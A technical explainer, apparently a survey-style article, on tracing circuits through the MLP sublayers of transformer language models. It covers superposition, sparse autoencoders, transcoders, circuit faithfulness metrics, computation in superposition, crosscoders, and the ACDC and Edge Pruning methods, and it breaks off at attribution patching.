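# Tracing circuits through the MLP sublayers of transformer language models

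## What is a circuit, and what part do MLP sublayers play in it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and nobody can read those numbers as rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model reaches its output by studying the weights and the intermediate values the model computes. In circuit analysis, one of the field's main methods, a researcher picks a behaviour, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and looks for the small part of the network that produces it. That part is called a circuit.

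Most current language models are transformers, in which a circuit can run through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one word to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayers process the information at each word separately. By 2023 researchers had described some circuits of attention heads in detail, but they had far less success with the MLP sublayers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

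### One token through one layer

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d_model numbers. In small models d_model may be a few hundred; in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. Each layer then adds something to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that all layers read from and write to.

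Take the token "parents" in "The parents", and let x be its vector on entering a layer. The layer updates x in two steps:

x_mid = x + Σ_h attn_h(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In the first step, each attention head h assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, takes a weighted sum of their vectors, passes that sum through a matrix and adds the result to x. This is how information about "The" can reach "parents". In the second step, the MLP sublayer works on the vector of "parents" alone, and it applies the same function at every position. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each sublayer uses it.) After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

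Since every sublayer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers. A researcher tracing a circuit can therefore ask how much each of these vectors contributed to the logit for "are".

Leaving out constant terms, the ordinary MLP has this form:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

The matrix W_in expands the vector to d_mlp numbers, where d_mlp is typically four times d_model. The nonlinearity σ is then applied to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GeLU is a smoother version. W_out then maps the result back to d_model numbers. The factor of four explains the two thirds mentioned above, because the two MLP matrices hold 4d² weights each, where d is d_model, while the four attention matrices hold d² each.

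A neuron is one of the d_mlp units in the middle. Neuron i reads from the residual stream through row i of W_in: it takes the dot product of that row with x, which is large when x points the same way as the row. It writes through column i of W_out. If a_i is the neuron's activation, the value after the nonlinearity, then

a_i = σ(w_in,i · x) and MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i w_out,i

With ReLU, a neuron whose dot product is 2 adds twice its output vector to the stream, and a neuron whose dot product is −3 adds nothing.

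Many current models use a gated MLP instead. Llama 3, for instance, has a version with the name SwiGLU, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The formula is

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two reading vectors and one writing vector, and its activation is the product of two readings: a_i = σ(w_gate,i · x) × (w_up,i · x). In SwiGLU σ is the SiLU function, z × sigmoid(z). Suppose the gate reading is 3 and the other reading is −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream almost six times over. If the gate reading is −3 instead, SiLU gives −0.14 and the activation shrinks to 0.28. A ReLU neuron can only be off or positive. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative,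 and the two signs may need separate descriptions.

### Nodes, edges and grain

Researchers define a circuit by treating the model's computation as a graph, with arrows running from earlier parts to later ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit C = (V, E) as a sparse subgraph of this graph that underlies the model's behaviour on a task. The nodes V are units of computation, and the edges E are weighted arrows that represent causal influence. They count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, because a neuron may matter at the token "parents" but be inactive at "The".

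The definition leaves open what a node is, and this choice decides how much a circuit can explain. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. If a node is a whole sublayer, the MLP is one node, and a circuit can show only that the MLP was involved. If a node is a neuron, the MLP has 512 nodes. If a node is a learned feature (explained below), the MLP has 4,096 nodes in the dictionary they examined most closely and 131,072 in their largest. Attention nodes can similarly be whole sublayers or single heads.

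Coarse nodes keep the graph small but hide the computation inside them. Fine nodes expose that computation, but they create many more possible edges (262,144 between two layers of 512 neurons), and the strength of an edge through an MLP can change from one input to the next. Circuits also differ in scope, since an edge that is essential on one prompt may be irrelevant over a whole dataset. Barez and colleagues separate work that looks for the components behind a capability, tested over a dataset, from work that traces how the model processed a single prompt.

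### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons seem like the obvious fine-grained nodes because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes them special directions in the MLP's hidden layer. The residual stream has no comparable directions, since one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the neighbouring matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what a neuron represents than what a single coordinate of the residual stream represents.

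Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A circuit diagram that includes such a neuron shows that it fired, but not which of its meanings applied.

A popular explanation is superposition. It starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. In n dimensions, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. So a model can store more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap a little.

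For example, three features can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0) for Korean text, B = (−0.5, 0.87) for citations and C = (−0.5, −0.87) for HTTP requests. To find how strongly a feature is present, we take the dot product of its direction with the stored vector, then apply ReLU.

| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
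| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, they come back at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rare. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of tokens, two or more occur together on about 1% of the tokens where any feature is present. If each occurs independently on half of all tokens, that share rises to 57%.

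The example also produces polysemantic neurons. Suppose the two coordinates are the activations of two gated neurons, which can be positive or negative. The first neuron has an activation of 1 for Korean text and −0.5 for either of the other concepts. The second is positive for citations and negative for HTTP requests. Neither neuron represents just one concept, but their two activations together distinguish all three.

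Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can lead small networks to such arrangements. Their networks squeeze n features into m dimensions with a matrix W and then try to recover them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

Here W_i is the direction of feature i and I_i is its importance. The first term penalizes failing to represent a feature, and the second penalizes interference. If every importance is 1, the triangle above has a first term of 0 and a second term of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of only 1, so the triangle is worse for the linear network. With the ReLU, and one feature present at a time, negative interference adds no loss, so the triangle's loss is 0. When the researchers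 trained networks on five features in two dimensions, the networks given dense features stored two at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon.

That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis, and the paper calls it very unclear how far its toy results generalise. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence, since they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron with two meanings even though the layer stores no features in overlapping directions. The way neurons represent features also varies with depth. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*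 (2023) used classifiers restricted to k neurons to detect features of the input. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful directions are not the neurons, something has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list:

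f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature, and the SAE has more features than x has dimensions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer active features. Researchers care about the number of active features, whose average per token is called the L0. They cannot train on that count directly because a tiny change in a weight almost never alters it, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They penalize the sum of the activations instead. The SAE could lower this penalty without changing its output by making every activation smaller and every decoder column longer, so researchers usually fix the columns at length 1.

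In the triangle example, an SAE with the correct features would have A, B and C as its three decoder columns. If the encoder uses the same three directions and both bias vectors are zero, the vector (1, 0) activates one feature and is reconstructed exactly. The vector (0.5, 0.87) activates two features at 0.5 each, and its reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half of the original, with a squared error of 0.25. The L0 over these two tokens is 1.5. Real SAEs also leave errors, and a circuit with SAE features as nodes often includes the unexplained remainder as an extra node, called the error node.

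Researchers can train an SAE on an MLP's neurons, on its output or on the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained one on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons, and found its features easier to interpret than the neurons. But an SAE describes the state at only one place in the model, so it doesn't show how an MLP turns one state into the next.

### How to score a circuit

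Researchers usually test whether a candidate circuit accounts for the behaviour by ablation, which means switching off some nodes and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets their activations to 0. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

The test also needs a measure of the behaviour, m. For subject and verb agreement, Arora and colleagues take the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Write m(M) for the average of this number in the intact model, m(∅) for its value when all nodes are ablated, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(C̄) for its value when the circuit itself is ablated. Then

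Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact model scores "are" higher than "is" by 4.5, and the fully ablated model does so by 0.5. With only the circuit running, the difference is 3.9, so faithfulness is (3.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.85. With only the circuit ablated, the difference is 1.1, so completeness is (1.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.15. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

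A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. If ablating the circuit left the difference at 3.3, completeness would be 0.70. The circuit would still suffice to produce most of the behaviour, but so could other parts of the model that the circuit doesn't include. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, when the nodes outside the circuit push the model towards the wrong answer.

Papers also use the word "faithful" in other senses. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks that imitate an MLP. Their "faithfulness loss" is a reconstruction error, the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output. They also measure faithfulness by how much the model's prediction loss rises when the transcoder replaces the MLP. Both measures evaluate a substitute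 for one sublayer, averaged over general text, rather than a circuit or a particular behaviour. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a circuit drawn from the transcoder will score well under ablation.

An explanation has mechanistic faithfulness to the degree that it goes through the same intermediate steps as the model. Suppose a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas in two steps, first Texas and then Austin, while an explanation connects Dallas directly to Austin. Their outputs always match, so a researcher has to change the intermediate step to detect the difference, for example by overwriting the model's internal value for Texas with the one for California. The model then answers Sacramento, while the explanation has no Texas step to overwrite and still predicts Austin. Below, "circuit faithfulness" means the ablation score, and the other two keep their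 own names.

### Why attention came first

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. These models are easier to analyze because each attention head is linear once its attention weights are fixed, and linear operations can be multiplied out. For a model with one layer of attention, the logits become a sum of terms. One is the direct path, W_U W_E, where W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns vectors into logits. Each head adds another term, in which the attention weights set how much each source token contributes and the matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E determines how that token shifts the logits. W_V and W_O are the head's reading and writing matrices. Every term maps input tokens to output tokens, so a researcher can inspect it as a table of token pairs without interpreting the vectors in between.

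They found that one-layer models combine statistics on adjacent tokens with patterns of the form "A … B, therefore C". Two-layer models contain induction heads, which continue repeated text. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, and a head in the second layer uses these marks to find where the current token last occurred and copies the token that came next. The heads did this even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

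The method fails on an MLP only at the nonlinearity. In a one-layer model, the value that enters a neuron's nonlinearity is still a linear function of the tokens, and in the last layer of any model, the neuron's effect on the logits is also linear, apart from normalisation. The nonlinearity between these two steps prevents anyone from multiplying the weights through from tokens to logits. Getting past it requires knowing what the neuron's activation means. The team had little success in working this out, except for neurons about 5% of the way into a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work. They also warned that the understandable share of a normal model was smaller than the one third of parameters outside the MLPs, because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

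Half a year later, *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described the MLP layers as "a major blocker to further progress". The paper compared weights to a compiled program's code and activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables hold. In blinded tests on models with a standard activation function, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35% of MLP neurons.

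## Why is it hard to trace a circuit through an MLP sublayer?

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the vectors that enter an MLP and another on the vectors that leave it, and people can interpret the features of both. The polysemantic neurons in between would then no longer need labels. But a circuit also needs edges, which should measure how strongly each feature before the MLP drives each feature after it. In general, no single number can measure this for a pair of features, because of the MLP's equation.

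### The connection between two features

Let u be the direction of an upstream feature in the residual stream, and let v be the direction along which we read a downstream feature from the MLP's output. For a ReLU MLP, with a bias b_i that shifts the threshold of each neuron, that reading is

v · MLP(x) = Σ_i (v · w_out,i) ReLU(w_in,i · x + b_i)

Now add a small amount ε of u to x. The input to neuron i changes by ε(w_in,i · u). If the neuron is on, its activation changes by the same amount, and if it is off, its activation stays at zero. The reading along v therefore changes by ε times

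vᵀ W_out D(x) W_in u = Σ_i d_i(x) (v · w_out,i)(w_in,i · u)

Here D(x) is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_i(x) is 1 if neuron i is on for the input x and 0 if it is off. The product W_out D(x) W_in is the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The whole expression is the slope from u to v.

Each term in the sum consists of a switch and a fixed number that depends only on the weights. The sum has a term for every neuron in the layer, and the switches depend on all of x, including features unrelated to u.

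Two neurons are enough to show the consequences. Let the upstream features A and B have activations a and b, and let the reading of the downstream feature C be

C = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) − ReLU(a − b)

We call the two units the sum neuron and the difference neuron. Both read A with weight +1, but the sum neuron writes to C with weight +2 and the difference neuron with weight −1. The slope of C with respect to a is therefore 2 if only the sum neuron is on, −1 if only the difference neuron is on, and 1 if both are on.

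| a, b | Input to sum neuron | Input to difference neuron | C | Slope of C in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 | +2 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |

So A promotes C on two of these inputs and suppresses it on the other. The average slope is 2/3, but C cannot have that slope at any input. The average would also change if the dataset contained more inputs like (1, 2).

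Even on a single input, the slope is accurate only for small changes. At (1, 0.5), removing A lowers C by only 0.5, instead of the 1 predicted from the slope of +1, because both neurons switch off once a has fallen to 0.5.

### From two neurons to 3,072

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that appears in much of this research, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so the slope between one pair of features is a sum of 3,072 terms. With 50 active features before the MLP and 50 after it, a single token in a single layer involves 2,500 slopes and about 7.7 million terms. GPT-2 also uses GeLU rather than ReLU, so d_i(x) can be any number between about −0.13 and 1.13 instead of just 0 or 1, and few neurons drop out of the sum entirely.

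This matters mainly when no handful of neurons dominates the sum, and Dunefsky and colleagues note that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons. In the extreme case, where all 3,072 terms have a size of 0.01 and random signs, the sum will typically have a size of about 0.55. That is 55 times the size of any single term, and no small group of neurons accounts for it. The terms in real sums may vary more in size, and Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits can be quite small.

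One could also try to make most of the slopes negligible. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes jointly training one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, with a training objective that favors a sparse Jacobian between their features. This reduces the number of edges, but each remaining edge is still a derivative at one input and may differ at another.

Gated MLPs add a further complication. Write g_i for a neuron's gate reading and p_i for its other reading, so that its activation is σ(g_i) p_i. By the product rule, the slope of the activation along u is

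σ′(g_i)(w_gate,i · u) p_i + σ(g_i)(w_up,i · u)

Suppose one unit of u raises both readings of the SwiGLU neuron from the previous section by 1, and that the gate reading is 3 and the other reading is −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and the slope of SiLU at 3 is about 1.09, so the slope along u is 1.09 × (−2) + 2.86 = 0.68. If other features lower the second reading to −3, the slope becomes −0.41, so the effect of u changes sign even though the gate reading is still 3. In a ReLU MLP the slope stays constant until some neuron switches on or off, whereas in a gated MLP it shifts with almost any change in the input. If feature A feeds only the gate and feature B feeds only the other reading, p_i, the slope for A is proportional to p_i and so depends on how active B is. The slope for B likewise depends on how active A is.

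### Size or generality

Dunefsky and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. A researcher can keep every neuron in the circuit, which then describes the MLP on all inputs but is too large to read. The researcher can instead replace the MLP with its slopes at one input. This leaves one edge per pair of features, but the edges hold only for that input.

They illustrate the second problem with a feature for Polish surnames. A researcher who wants to know what activates some feature after the MLP might take one sentence, overwrite the activations of the features before the MLP one by one, and find that the Polish-surname feature is important. An edge drawn between the two features on this evidence could mislead, because the evidence comes from a single sentence. The downstream feature might respond to surnames of any kind, but a sentence without an English surname cannot reveal that an English-surname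 feature would have activated it too. There may also be sentences in which the Polish-surname feature fires and the downstream feature does not.

The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Let A be the Polish-surname feature and B a feature for sports reports. In a sports report with b = 2, a surname with a = 1 pushes C up with a slope of 2. In a text with b = 0.2 and a weaker surname feature (a = 0.5), the surname pushes C down. Each finding is correct for the text it came from but doesn't describe how surnames affect C in general.

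Averaging over many sentences gives a somewhat more general result, but it hides how much the surname mattered in each one. A useful edge would provide both a fixed connection that depends only on the weights and a separate factor for the current input. Attention heads come close to this, since for each pair of tokens a single attention weight multiplies a fixed matrix. In an MLP, thousands of numbers that vary with the input sit in the middle of the matrix product and can't be factored out.

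### Why a ReLU can be harmless

Transcoders, the learned substitutes for an MLP, also contain a ReLU. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that this ReLU is acceptable, even though the one in the MLP is an obstacle, because the sparsity constraint gives the units of the learned layer interpretable meanings, so the units can themselves be nodes of the circuit.

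In the two-neuron example, suppose people could interpret the sum neuron as "A and B together" and the difference neuron as "A without B". A researcher could then make both neurons nodes in the graph. A and B each enter the sum neuron with weight +1. A enters the difference neuron with weight +1, and B enters it with weight −1. The sum and difference neurons write to C with weights +2 and −1, respectively. All six edges are constant. The ReLU is a problem only when it is hidden between nodes. Here, the slope from A to C still varies, but the graph explains the variation by showing which of the two neurons are on.

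The same holds for a wide learned layer, provided that few of its units are active at a time. If an upstream feature has activation f_i and output direction d_i, and a unit of the learned layer has the reading direction e_j, then the upstream feature contributes

f_i (e_j · d_i)

to the input of that unit. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every input. Edges into ordinary neurons are just as constant, so what the learned layer adds is not linearity. It adds units that are worth having as nodes, and few enough of them at once that the graph stays readable.

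An edge can stay constant while its effect varies between inputs. Suppose the edge is a dot product of 0.8, the upstream feature has an activation of 2, and the unit has a bias of −1. The unit's activation is then 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If another feature contributes −1 on a different input, the total is −0.4 and the unit stays off, although the edge is still 0.8. Ge and colleagues therefore say only that we can largely expect the downstream feature to fire again when its main contributor does, unless features with negative edges intervene.

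### Why a network would share its neurons

So far we have assumed that each feature depends on many neurons and each neuron serves many features. It isn't obvious why training would produce such a network when it could dedicate each neuron to a single feature. The main theoretical explanation is that a layer can compute more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons.

Computational superposition, in which a layer extracts or computes more features than it has neurons, goes beyond the superposition described in the previous section. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes it from representational superposition, in which the residual stream only stores features that the model has already computed. In an early example of computational superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 input features. Since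 |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features without sharing. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how far computations can share neurons in principle. In their task, universal AND, a layer receives m features that are each 0 or 1, with at most s active at once. For every pair of features, a linear map must be able to read from the neurons whether both are active. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

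Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. Each neuron outputs the number of its inputs that are active, minus one, or zero if none are. To read the AND of two features, one averages over all the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.1. P stands for "surname", Q for "Polish spelling", R for "sports report" and S for some other feature. About 100 neurons connect to both P and Q, and we average over them to read "P and Q".

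| Active features | What the 100 neurons do | Reading of "P and Q" |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | all output 1 | 1 |
| P, Q, R | about 90 output 1, and 10 that also connect to R output 2 | 1.1 |
| P, R | about 10 that also connect to R output 1 | 0.1 |
| R, S | about 1 that also connects to both outputs 1 | 0.01 |

The readings are easy to tell apart, and the same 10,000 neurons serve all 499,500 pairs. The method works because few features are active at a time. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that sparse inputs let a model reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations. If 50 other features were active, each of the 100 neurons would connect to about five of them, and the reading would be useless.

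Such a layer would be very hard to trace. Each neuron connects to about 100 features and so takes part in about 4,950 ANDs. A researcher who examined one neuron would see it fire for thousands of unrelated combinations of features. The feature "Polish surname" exists only as an average over 100 such neurons, so ablating any one of them changes the reading by about 1%.

The numbers in the example are averages, and some combinations of features will by chance share more neurons than others. To keep the error below ε for every pair, Hänni and colleagues need a width on the order of log⁸ m / ε² for large m and fixed s. If the inputs overlap, as features in a residual stream presumably do, the required width grows as √m / ε², up to logarithmic factors. For comparison, giving each pair its own neuron would require about m²/2 neurons.

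These statements are about very large m. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that log⁸ m (base 2) is already about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The theorem shows that sharing takes fewer neurons once m is large enough, but not how much a layer of realistic size would gain.

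There is also a limit to how many features a layer can compute by sharing neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network whose weights can be chosen to compute any given list of m′ ANDs. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits, and the weights have to hold those bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Conversely, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, which is some 800,000 for 3,072 neurons, ignoring constant factors. Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, since the number that n neurons can store may grow exponentially with n.

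Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound when inputs have a small, fixed number of active features. It assigns a random set of neurons to each output, rather than to each input, and routes both inputs of an AND to that set. Universal AND can use a much smaller width without contradicting the bound, because in that version every input has its own coordinate and the outputs need not fit into a small space.

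### Do trained networks compute this way?

Both constructions use hand-designed weights and assume that features are strictly on or off and that few are active in any input. Real features may be continuous or dense. Hänni and colleagues concede that their whole way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

Evidence from training is limited to small networks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call a layer's computation superposed if the layer has fewer neurons than output features. In two-layer networks trained on sparse ANDs, they found the second construction's output-based routing in the signs of the learned weights.

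Shi and colleagues review another line of experiments that shows how easy it is to misread such results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than a network would get by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which they took as a sign that it was computing more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the network's advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

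Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also removed the mixing, and they changed the loss function. With squared error, the network still handled half of the features and dropped the others. With higher powers of the error, which give large errors more weight, it spread its errors over all 100. In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They checked this by moving one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, and the strongest output moved with it in every pair they tested. So gradient descent can find shared codes of this kind, but whether it does depends on the loss. These toy tasks are not next-token prediction, and they don't show how much of a language model's computation has this form.

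Hänni and colleagues expect a network that relies heavily on superposition to have few sparse features confined to one neuron or a handful. The small trained network uses 5 to 7 neurons per feature, fewer than their construction uses. The middle layers of language models also contain neurons that appear to be dedicated to single features, which fits poorly with an extreme version of their prediction.

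Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear map can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights. A researcher who can read "Polish surname" from a layer's activations therefore hasn't shown that training put it there, or that any later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues apply the same caution to features that SAEs find. Before including such a feature in a circuit, a researcher has to show that changing it changes what the model does next.

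### When several layers build one feature

A computation can also be spread over several MLPs. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from the company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain how this follows from the residual stream. Leaving out attention, two consecutive layers compute

x₂ = x₀ + MLP₁(x₀) + MLP₂(x₀ + MLP₁(x₀))

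If the output of the first MLP barely affects the input to certain neurons in the second, then for those neurons the last term is close to MLP₂(x₀). The two MLPs then work almost in parallel, like a single MLP with the neurons of both. A feature that needs 100 neurons could use 50 from each layer, which is called cross-layer superposition.

A researcher who studies one MLP at a time would see each layer write "Polish surname" at half strength, and might mistake the second contribution for a separate step that depends on the first. Features that persist in the residual stream also complicate the circuit graph. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features are present from layer L onwards, and the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third. Separate SAEs for the five layers from L to L+4 would produce 13 features with many arrows between them, most of which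 only show that a feature persists. Ideally, the graph would be simple and have only three features.

To look for such features in a real model, they trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. Each crosscoder feature has one activation but a separate output vector for each layer, and the length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present there. Most features were strongest in one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many were substantially present in most layers.

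This pattern could mean that several layers build a feature together, but as Lindsey and colleagues point out, it would look the same if one layer produced the feature and the next amplified it. The output vectors can also be misleading. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on improved crosscoders, reports that in standard crosscoders the lengths of these vectors are spread evenly across layers, although on average only one or two layers drive each feature's activation. To distinguish joint construction from amplification, one would have to trace what each layer's neurons read, which again involves the sums over neurons that made the circuit hard to trace in the first place.

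## What do ablation and gradient methods recover when the MLP is left as it is?

The sums over thousands of neurons are a problem only for researchers who want to see inside an MLP. The first automatic circuit-finding methods avoided this problem because they treated each MLP sublayer as a single node. Later methods also left the MLP unchanged, but they placed SAEs around it and used gradients to estimate how strongly one feature affects another.

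### MLPs as single nodes

All these methods build on activation patching. A researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and stores the model's activations on both. The researcher then runs the first prompt again, but overwrites one node's activation a with its value from the second prompt. The change in the measured behaviour m is the node's indirect effect:

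IE = m(x_clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

If patching the output of one MLP lowers the preference for "are" over "is" from 4.5 to 1.5, the indirect effect is −3. Since the residual stream is a sum, we can also patch a single edge by changing what one component contributes to the input of one later component and leaving its other contributions unchanged.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it patches the incoming edges one at a time and uses KL divergence to measure how far the remaining graph's predictions are from the model's. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes it permanently. On prompts like "The war lasted from 1517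 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The search is slow, because every edge needs its own test, and the order of the tests can matter. Suppose an MLP computes

ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

and both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other. The output is 1 if either input is 1. Removing A's edge changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. Removing B's edge then lowers the output to 0, so that edge stays. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep A and delete B. In one of their own cases, Conmy and colleagues also found that the order affected the result.

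Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the search with an optimisation. They give each edge from component j to component i a mask z_ji between 0 and 1, so that component i receives

Σ_j [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j]

where y_j is component j's output on the clean prompt and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted one. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes most of them to zero. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1.

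"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compared Edge Pruning with ACDC on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges that matched the model's predictions as closely as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that got 79% of Boolean expressions right when instructed to evaluate them, compared with 82% for the whole model.

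ACDC and Edge Pruning are early methods, and the edges they find hold on average over one dataset of prompt pairs. The choice of corrupted prompts strongly affects the results. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

Ablation and gradient methods applied to a whole MLP don't show what happens inside it. In the example with the war, earlier work had attributed the comparison of years to the late MLPs. An edge into one of these MLPs shows that the MLP uses an earlier component's output, but not which of its 3,072 neurons use that output or how "17" leads to higher scores for the numbers from 18 to 99. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a circuit that reproduces the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent the computation.

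### Faster estimates and a benchmark

A cheaper alternative is attribution patching, which estimates the indirect effect from a gradient:

IE ≈ ∇_a m · (a_patch − a_clean)

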